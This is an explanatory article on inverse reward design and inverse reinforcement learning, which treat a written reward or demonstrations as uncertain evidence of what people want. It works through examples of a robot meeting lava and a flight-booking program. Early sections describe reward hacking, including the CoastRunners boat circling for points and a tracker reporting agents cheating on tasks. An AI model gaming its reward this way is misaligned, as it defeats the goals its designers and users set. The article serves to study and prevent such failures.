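# Inverse reward design and other methods that treat rewards as uncertain evidence of what people want

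## Why would a reward differ from what people want?

Inverse reward design treats the reward function that an AI system's designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour with a number. The system searches for the behaviour with the highest score, so a gap in the rule can lead to bad behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method because designers check a reward against the situations they have in mind, and the system later encounters situations that nobody anticipated. Related methods use other evidence, such as a demonstration (a recorded example of a person doing the task) or a person's choice between two options. In all of these methods, the system continues to consider several possible rewards where the evidence does not single one out.

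### Rewards, policies and paths

These methods grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers call the system an agent, whether it is a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer.

The standard mathematical description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use has five parts. The first two are a set of states (for a robot on a grid, the squares it can stand on) and a set of actions (one step north, south, east or west). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, so the model can include wheels that sometimes slip. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a horizon sets the number of steps before the task ends.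 The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state and at every time step. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states called a trajectory, usually written ξ (the Greek letter xi). The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, and "optimizing a reward" means looking for that policy.

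Scoring every state by hand is hopeless in anything larger than a toy, so designers often score features instead. A feature is a measured property of a state or path, such as the number of grass squares crossed. In a linear reward each feature has a weight, and the total for a path is the weighted sum:

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here φ₁(ξ) is the amount of the first feature along the path, and w₁ is the number of points per unit of that feature. With −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, a path over five dirt squares and one grass square scores 5 × (−1) + 1 × (−3) = −8. Both point values are penalties, so the best path is the one whose total is closest to zero.

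The weights work as exchange rates. With these weights, the agent will cross two extra dirt squares to avoid one grass square, but not four. It applies the same rate everywhere, even where the designer would have wanted a different one. A property without a weight effectively has a weight of zero, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in a property that has one.

### The true reward and the proxy

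A Markov decision process includes a reward function but doesn't specify where it comes from. A person has to write it, or a program has to learn it from data that people supply. Either way, the function that the system receives or learns is called the proxy reward. It may differ from the true reward, also called the intended reward, which would express what the designer or user wants in every situation. The true reward is an idealization that nobody has written out, so the system needs a proxy.

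The most common way to get a proxy wrong is probably to leave something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest route, and the robot will probably knock it over, because the vase has no weight in the reward and going around it would take longer. Harm to a part of the environment that the proxy leaves out is called a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such thing. Disrupting the environment is also more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves.

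In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that its researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal. The agent they trained found a higher-scoring strategy, which DeepMind (2020) describes as going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over.

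*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy is "unhackable" relative to a true reward if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total. The boat race fails this test because a boat that leaves the course to circle for targets gains points and loses the race. The definition is demanding, since a single change of policy that raises one total and lowers the other makes a proxy hackable.

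Amodei and colleagues point out that better training does not cure these problems, because a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A more capable box-moving agent finds the route through the vase sooner. Amodei and colleagues also expected reward hacking to matter more as agents improved, because an agent may need some sophistication to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Current systems still show the gap between reward and what people want. The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reported in December 2026 that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and in 18.6% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These rates alone are not enough to tell which flaw in training produced the cheating.

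### Keeping several rewards possible

If the proxy may be wrong, one response is to ask which true rewards could plausibly have led to it, rather than treating it as the definition of the task. This can be done with Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities given evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. It then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Rescaling the products to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

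Suppose a cleaning robot starts with even odds on whether the owner of an office wants loose papers kept or thrown away. The owner picks a sheet off the floor and puts it on the desk. An owner who wants papers kept would do this eight times in ten, and an owner who wants them thrown away would do it twice in ten. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these rates gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "keep" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "throw away". Rescaled to add up to 1, the robot's probabilities should be 80% for "keep" and 20% for "throw away". If both kinds of owner were equally likely to pick up the sheet, the odds would stay even, however many sheets the owner picked up.

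That conclusion depended mostly on the eight in ten and two in ten figures, which were assumptions. An assumption about how likely a person is to produce a given piece of evidence if a given reward is the true one is called an observation model. Every method that infers rewards from people needs one, and a bad one leads to high confidence in the wrong reward.

An agent that treats several rewards as possible keeps the whole posterior and scores each plan under every reward that still has some probability. This gives each plan a spread of scores, and a wide spread means the evidence has not settled whether the plan is any good. An agent that uses a point estimate, a single fitted reward with no measure of its uncertainty, gets only one score per plan and so can't detect this. In real applications, the possible rewards usually form a continuous range of weights instead of a short list, which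 makes the arithmetic much harder but doesn't change the idea.

### Dirt, grass and lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, an engineer building a robot that travels to a target. Alice expects the robot to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognize them and writes a reward that favours quick routes and discourages crossing grass. Once deployed, the robot comes to lava. The perception system was never trained on lava, so its classification is meaningless and the reward computed from it is arbitrary. As a result, the robot may drive straight into the lava.

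A version with small numbers makes the difficulty exact. Three rewards are possible, in points per square:

| Reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| R2 | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| R3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

R1 and R2 both fit someone who wants a short path and prefers to avoid grass. They differ only on lava. R3 fits someone who also wants a short path but doesn't particularly care about grass.

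Alice writes the reward for a situation called the training environment, where the robot can cross either 4 dirt squares or 2 grass squares. Neither path touches lava, so the totals are the same under R1 and R2: −4 for the dirt path and −6 for the grass path. The robot therefore takes the dirt path under both rewards.

After the reward is finished, the robot acts in a new situation, called the test environment. Here it can cross 1 dirt square and 1 lava square, or take a detour over 6 dirt squares. The detour scores −6 under both rewards. The lava path scores −1 + 0 = −1 under R1, so the robot crosses the lava, but −1 − 10 = −11 under R2, so it takes the detour.

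Suppose Alice wants R2 but writes R1. The robot will do exactly what she wants in every test in the training environment, because her mistake affects its behaviour only when lava is within reach.

### From reward design to rewards as evidence

The study of rewards as things that somebody has to choose goes back to a 2009 paper about evolution, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Singh, Lewis and Barto distinguished the reward that drives an agent's learning from the fitness by which an outside observer judges its life, and asked which reward leads to the highest fitness. In one experiment, a simulated creature lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the creature could not eat while it was thirsty.

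Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those included a penalty for thirst. But when a reward made relief from thirst too valuable, the creature drank so often that it did not eat enough. So a reward that differs from the real goal can be the better choice, because a creature with limited learning ability gets to the food faster if the reward also encourages it to drink.

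Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt this set-up as the reward design problem. A designer has a true reward in mind, a description of the environment, a set of proxies to choose from and some expectation of how the agent will behave under each. The task is to pick a proxy under which the agent's behaviour scores well on the true reward. In the 2009 experiments, departing from fitness is useful because the agent is limited, whereas in the 2017 paper the designer is limited and departs from the true reward by mistake.

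*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came between the two and organized loose worries about accidents into five research problems. The first two, side effects and reward hacking, arise from a wrong objective. The other three were oversight when checking the agent's work takes a lot of resources, safe exploration during learning, and robustness when conditions differ from those of training. Among several suggestions for side effects, Amodei and colleagues included a paragraph on reward uncertainty. An agent could start with a probability distribution over rewards in which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, which would give it a reason to avoid large effects. One difficulty they noted is that someone must define the baseline from which to measure change.

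That suggestion relies on a general prior that doesn't depend on what the designer wrote. The 2017 proposal derives the uncertainty from the specific reward the designer wrote and the environment they wrote it for. Researchers had long treated human behaviour as evidence about rewards, especially in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that writing a reward function is also human behaviour, and so needs its own observation model. Their model assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true reward.

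They compare the result to the way people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, although the words don't imply it, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Just as listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, an agent can consider what else the designer could have written, and for which surroundings. Alice wrote her reward for lawns and dirt paths and had no reason to mention lava, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

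## What do demonstrations leave undecided about the reward?

Instead of writing a reward, Alice could steer the robot through the training environment herself and record each trip. The simplest way to learn from these demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses no reward and trains a policy to predict the action Alice took in each situation. Its weakness is that actions that suited the training environment may not suit a different one. If Alice always turned left at the gate because the path lay on the left, the robot may well turn left at the gate in a garden where the path lies on the right.

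Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, uses the same recordings to infer a reward under which Alice's behaviour makes sence, and the robot then uses that reward to make a new plan for the new garden. Ng and Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They favoured rewards over copied policies because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. This argument holds only if the inferred reward is the right one, and demonstrations often don't provide enough information to determine that.

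Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the expert's action is taken in every state, Pₐ the table for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a and in every state,

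(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that the expert collects from each starting state. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those that any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that satisfy it using rules of thumb, which need not select the expert's actual reward. They preferred rewards that left a wide gap between the best action and the second best, and rewards that were small and mostly zero.

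Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. It works by matching feature counts. If the robot crosses as much dirt and as much grass as Alice does on average, its average total reward equals hers under any reward that is linear in those features. The guarantee covers only the environment where Alice gave the demonstrations, because in a new one the robot has no counts of hers to match.

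### Fitting one reward with maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require, which is the one with the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread). In an environment without chance, it gives each path ξ the probability

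P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where w·φ(ξ) is the path's total reward and Z(w) adds up the exponentials for all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal totals are equally likely, and each extra point makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is an observation model: it allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is w·φ(ξ) − log Z(w). When a weight changes slightly, the first term changes by the path's feature count, and the second by the count that the model expects on average. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) is therefore

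gradient = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

If Alice crosses less grass than the current weights predict, the grass weight goes down. Fitting stops when the predicted counts match Alice's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They tested the method on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips held back from training, the most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. But training and testing used the same road network, so the experiment only tested prediction in familiar surroundings.

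In the lava example, suppose Alice records 100 trips in the training environment, 88 over the four dirt squares and 12 over the two grass squares. The formula gives these proportions, rounded, for someone whose weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass. We fix the dirt weight at −1 and start the grass and lava weights at zero. The model then predicts the grass path on 98% of trips, or about 1.96 grass squares per trip, while Alice averages 0.24. The gradient on the grass weight starts at 0.24 − 1.96 = −1.72, so the weight falls until it reaches about −3.

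Alice's average count for lava is zero, and so is the expected count, because no path in the training environment touches lava. The gradient on the lava weight is therefore 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, and the weight stays at its starting value. Here that value is zero, so the fit ends at R1, the reward that makes lava free, and the robot drives across the lava in the test environment. If the weight had started at −10, the fit would have ended at R2 and the robot would have taken the detour. A thousand more trips through the same garden would make no difference. The penalties on large weights that programmers often add would make things worse here, because they would pull the lava weight towards zero and nothing in the data would counteract them.

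### Keeping the whole posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability for every reward instead of fitting one. Their observation model works action by action:

P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, R))

Q(s, a, R) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R is the true reward. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a high β the person almost always takes the best one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions together, and then by the prior, gives the posterior up to a constant.

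This action-based model is similar to the maximum-entropy model but can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. On the taxi data, the action-based model did slightly worse, matching 77.3% of the distance.

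The constant is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move from one possibility to another, visiting each in proportion to its probability. Their version starts from a random reward and its optimal policy. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and, if the old policy is no longer optimal, updates it. If the new reward is more probable, the method always moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a chance equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. The constant cancels in this ratio. They proved that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, assuming a uniform prior and a limit on reward size that shrinks as the number of states grows.

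The posterior in the lava example can be computed by hand. If R1, R2 and R3 have equal priors, β is 1 and the choice of path is a single action, someone with R1 or R2 takes the dirt path with probability 0.88, and someone with R3 takes it with probability 0.12. After one trip over dirt, R1 and R2 have 47% each and R3 has 6%. After five such trips, R3 is close to zero and R1 and R2 have about 50% each, where they will stay. The demonstrations can't determine whether the lava path scores −1 or −11, and the posterior represents this uncertainty while the fitted weights do not.

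An agent can still discard this information by planning with the average reward of the posterior, which Ramachandran and Amir proved minimizes the expected loss. After one demonstration the average lava weight is about −4.7, so the lava path scores about −5.7 against −6 for the detour, and the robot crosses the lava despite a 47% chance that this path scores −11. More demonstrations don't change its choice, because the probability of R2 never quite reaches 50%.

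The even split on lava came entirely from the prior, so the choice of prior matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, showed that a uniform prior over rewards isn't neutral about behaviour. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of the allowed rewards than others, so the prior favours them before anyone has demonstrated anything. They constructed priors that treat all policies in the training environment alike, and derived a formula for the average of the compatible rewards. This removes one arbitrary choice, but it can't determine how bad lava is when the training garden has none.

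### Why different rewards explain the same behaviour

Demonstrations leave the reward partly undecided even for terrain the person has driven on, not just for terrain like lava that was absent from the training environment. In the maximum-entropy fit above, the dirt weight was fixed at −1. If it also starts at zero and is free to move, the fit ends at about +0.4 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The dirt path then scores 1.6 and the grass path −0.4. This is the same 2-point difference as between −4 and −6, so the model predicts Alice's trips just as well, even though driving on dirt now earns points. In the test environment the robot takes the detour, as Alice wants, but it would choose a detour of sixty squares over one of six because each extra dirt square adds to the score.

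A more general source of ambiguity is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number v(s) to each state, then changes the reward for each action by adding v(s) for the current state and subtracting γ times the expected v of the next state. The amount subtracted when the agent enters a state is added back when it leaves, so over a long run all the changes cancel except v of the starting state. No policy can influence that value, so all policies keep their ranking.

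Suppose v is 10 for the kitchen and zero elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The robot now loses 9 points when it goes through the kitchen door and gains 10 on the next step, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the robot is moved to a building where the same door leads to a storeroom, it still loses the 9 points but never gains the 10. The two rewards are interchangeable in the first building but not in the second, so a reward that perfectly fits demonstrations from the first can still fail to transfer.

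Researchers call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most existing methods pick one member arbitrarily and don't estimate how much loss that choice could cause. They propose finding the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and reporting that loss as the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. In the lava example, with R1 and R2 both feasible, crossing loses 5 points if R2 is true and the detour loses 5 if R1 is true. Choosing between them by coin toss has an expected loss of 2.5 in either case, and no policy has a better worst case. So Alice's demonstrations have an uninformativeness of 2.5 for this test, and zero for another trip through the training environment.

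### Learning from two environments

The kitchen example also suggests a remedy. Shaping cancels only for a particular transition rule, so demonstrations of the same task under a second rule could expose it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) works out when two experts are enough. It assumes that both experts have the same reward, states and actions, and that the learner knows both policies and both transition rules exactly. It also assumes that each expert follows the policy that is optimal when acting randomly earns a small bonus. Because of the bonus, each expert takes every action with some probability, so the policy reveals how much better one action is than another. With one expert, the only remaining unknowns are the shaping numbers, one for each state.

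With two experts, there are two unknown numbers per state. Each state and action gives one equation, because both experts must lead to the same reward there. Rolland and colleagues proved that the experts identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it is one less than the number of unknowns because the equations can't determine the constant, which never affects a choice in this setting. The condition can be easy to meet. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough that the setting for how moves went astray was 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. Two experts in the same environment can also meet the condition if they discount the future differently.

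In other cases no number of experts is enough. If part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather, a reward for sunshine changes nobody's behaviour, so it can't be recovered from behaviour and missing it does little harm. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the observed experts produces an optimal policy in one particular new environment. Roughly, the condition holds when observing another expert in that environment wouldn't narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to meet the condition for other patterns, although the reward itself remained unidentified.

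Restricting the reward to a few features helps too. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, demonstrations from two experts were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, but they were enough to identify the exact reward when it had to be a weighted sum of three accounting quantities. Using features does not help determine the reward for lava, because no path that Alice could have taken contained any.

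### When a small error allows a large regret

Exact knowledge of a policy would take infinitely many demonstrations. With a finite number, the fitted reward makes the experts approximately optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how badly an approximation can go wrong. Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment the actions have no effect on where the agent goes next. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. Suppose the learner recovers the exact opposite of the true reward, with a penalty for being in state 1. Both experts still look almost optimal, because they had almost no control over the outcome, and the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions decide whether the agent stays in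 state 1, the same reward leads to a regret of about 4.81. (Regret is the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one.)

They therefore replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with a matter of degree. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if planning with it has a regret of at most ε in every one of them. Their main theorem concerns a reward under which two experts are each within ε̂ of optimal in their own environments. It is then ε-transferable to all transition rules on the same states and actions, with

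ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

The angle θ measures how differently shaping works in the two environments. When the difference is small, θ is close to zero and ε is very large. The constants η and σ depend on the reward class and on how random the experts are. The proof assumes that the experts give every action nonzero probability, that every state gets visited, and that the bonus for randomness satisfies certain smoothness conditions. A companion theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close enough to the original.

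These theorems are reassuring, but the constants in their bounds can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, one factor in the bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case bounds and may be improvable. In their grid experiments, transfer did improve as the angle grew.

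The same problem can also arise when something is rare in the data. Suppose one recorded path in a thousand touches a single lava square, and a learned reward is right about everything except lava, which it counts as 0 instead of −10. Its average error per path is 10/1000 = 0.01 points, which would look excellent in a training report, but the regret in the test environment is still 5. Making lava ten times rarer cuts the error to 0.001 and does not change the regret. Low average error guarantees low regret only if the data give enough weight to the places where a new policy might go.

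Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include this requirement in their bounds. They learn from an expert in one environment and plan in another, for which they have recorded transitions but no demonstrations. Their bounds require coverage, which roughly means that whatever matters in the new environment must not be too much rarer in the data. If it is missing from the data, the bounds are infinite. Hao and colleagues also assume that the expert is optimal apart from the rewarded randomness, and that a convention, such as a known reward for doing nothing, has already settled which of the equivalent rewards to use. This second assumption sets aside the ambiguity that shaping creates.

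Error can also fall sharply while regret barely changes. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Hao and colleagues compared learning the reward before planning with doing both together. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method cut the squared error in the estimated value of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Since the choice of environment matters this much, it may help to let the learner make it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm pick, from a fixed list, the environment for the expert's next demonstration. It picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. When the algorithm could choose from 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in the mazes it picked worked as well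 as 100 spread evenly. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

They also tested the learned policies in 1,000 unseen environments, after 100 demonstrations in small random problems with 20 states. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, for training lists where all the environments differ from each other to a similar degree and for lists where the differences are uneven.

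| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| IRL, ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With a single training environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. The advantage that Ng and Russell claimed for rewards appeared only when the expert demonstrated in several environments. When those environments differed unevenly, the advantage was slight unless the algorithm chose the environments.

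Villin and colleagues also proved a bound on regret in environments outside the list, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal up to a known degree of randomness. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part stays the same size however many demonstrations the expert gives, because it depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list can reveal. For Alice's robot, this second part comes from the lava weight, and only adding a garden with lava to the list would reduce it.

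## How does inverse reward design infer the intended reward?

If Alice writes a reward instead of driving the robot through the garden herself, the robot receives a number for every feature. The numbers alone don't show that she thought hard about the −3 for grass but never considered lava, which has a zero. Inverse reward design (IRD) distinguishes the carefully chosen number from the unconsidered one by working out how much each could have affected the robot's behaviour in the garden she was writing for.

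### The designer's problem and its inverse

In the reward design problem, the designer picks a proxy reward from an available set so that the robot's behaviour earns a high true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the training environment with a world model, which is a Markov decision process without its reward. An agent model gives the probability that the robot takes each path in that world under each proxy.

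The robot faces the inverse problem. It has the world model, the set of proxies, the agent model and the proxy the designer chose, but not the true reward. It has to work out how probable each reward in a set of candidates is. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that the candidates need not come from the same set as the proxies. For example, Alice might write a simple weighted sum even though what she wants is more complicated.

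Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the 2017 paper's first author, described IRD on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a game with two turns. The person first looks at the training environment and picks a proxy reward. The robot then goes to an environment that the person did not know about and tries to earn as much true reward as it can. For example, a company that makes household robots might set up a variety of living rooms in a warehouse as its training environment, and have engineers adjust the reward until the robot tidies them properly. The robot needs to know about the warehouse because the finished reward alone would give it no reason to trust one weight more than another.

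Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the proxy by assuming that designers are more likely to write a proxy the more true reward it produces in the training environment. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that this is plausible because designers tend to work by trial and error, checking what a reward does in the training environment and correcting it.

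Mindermann and colleagues give an example in which Alice designs a reward function for a program that books flights. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function gives −1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight over a $7 nonstop flight that she would prefer. She adds −5 per stop, the program picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights, and nothing in the training flights reminded her of them, so on its next search the program books a cheap overnight flight.

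### From a proxy to a posterior

The observation model turns the assumption into a formula. The chance that a designer with true weights w* writes a proxy with weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the robot collects when it follows the proxy in the training environment. To compute this, the robot first plans in the training environment as if the proxy were correct, and adds up the features along the way. It then scores those features with w*, not with the proxy's own weights. The rationality parameter β now describes how reliably the designer picks good proxies.

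*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for something good enough, so that their choice falls short of the best by some fixed margin on average. The exponential distribution has the highest entropy of all those that fit this description. A wider margin means a lower β.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

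P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights and P(w) is its prior. The normalizing constant Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the features the robot would collect under that proxy. Dividing by Z̃(w) makes the proxies' probabilities add up to one. If the weights are continuous, the sum becomes an integral.

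In the lava example, suppose Alice has only two proxies to choose from. Both give −1 for dirt and 0 for lava, but one gives −3 for grass and the other gives −1. In the training garden, the robot crosses the four dirt squares under the first proxy and the two grass squares under the second. Alice writes the first. With β = 1 and equal priors for the three candidate rewards, the numbers are:

| True reward | Total on dirt path | Total on grass path | Likelihood | Posterior |
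|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| R2 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| R3 | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

The likelihood for R1 is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881. R2 differs from R1 only on lava, which neither path touches, so its likelihood is the same. The likelihood for R3 is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.119. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.881, gives the posterior.

R1 and R2 end up equally probable, even though Alice wrote exactly R1 and could not have written R2. The robot has learned that she probably dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about how she feels about lava.

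The dirt path scores −4 under all three rewards, so everything the robot learned came from dividing by the constant Z̃(w). Without that division, each reward would have kept its probability of one third. A total of −4 is the best available under R1 and R2 but the worst under R3, so a designer who wanted R3 would probably have written the other proxy.

For simplicity, the example uses a robot that always takes its best path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects the robot to follow the maximum-entropy formula, so it sometimes takes a worse path. Such a robot would take the dirt path on 88% of trips under the first proxy and 12% under the second. The two proxies' results would then differ less, and R3 would keep about 10% of the probability instead of 6%.

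### What the rationality parameter changes

At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, so the robot learns nothing and each reward keeps its probability of one third. As β rises, the probability of R3 drops quickly, to 6.3% at β = 1, 0.9% at β = 2 and about 0.002% at β = 5. Jeon and colleagues note that the probabilities turn into hard constraints in the limit of a perfect designer. The robot then discards every reward under which another available proxy would have produced better behaviour in training, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest as they were in the prior.

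The probabilities of R1 and R2 rise together towards 50% each, and they are equal at every value of β. In a garden without lava, Alice's reward works just as well if she forgets about lava, so even a perfect designer could forget it. The robot's doubt about lava therefore doesn't depend on thinking that Alice is careless.

The robot's doubt about grass depends on β. Suppose Alice wants R3 and writes the wrong proxy by mistake. At β = 1 the robot still gives R3 a 6% chance, while at β = 5 that chance is near zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple, and that it treats mistakes as independent and leaves out systematic bias. It doesn't fit a designer who always underrates one kind of harm, whatever the value of β.

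If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior equals the prior for features that the training environment never tests. The 2017 work used a Gaussian (bell curve) prior, which Hadfield-Menell told AXRP was a lazy choice. This prior makes good and bad surprises equally likely, so to the robot, an unfamiliar red square could as easily be a magic carpet that flies to the gold as lava.

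### Why the constant is costly

Z̃(w) has one term for each proxy, so two proxies give two terms, but if Alice can choose among ten values for each of ten weights, there are ten billion. For each term, the robot has to solve a separate planning problem to work out how it would behave under that proxy. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call a distribution like this "doubly intractable", because the sum is too long to compute and each term is also hard to compute.

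The Markov chain method that Ramachandran and Amir used for demonstrations doesn't avoid the problem, because Z̃(w) differs between candidate rewards and so doesn't cancel when the method compares two of them.

A second constant makes the posterior itself add up to one. It runs over the candidate true rewards instead of the proxies. Unlike the first, it drops out, and Mindermann and colleagues note that computing it would take no further planning anyway. The two are easy to confuse. One conference reviewer of "Inverse Reward Design" thought that the costly integral ran over true rewards and worried about "substantial confusion" at the core of the paper, but raised the score after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues clarified the section.

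The robot's behaviour under a proxy depends on that proxy and the training environment, not on what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues therefore plan once for each proxy, store the resulting paths and reuse them for every candidate reward. This reduces computation without any approximation. It works for a few hundred proxies but not for ten billion.

### Sampling the proxies

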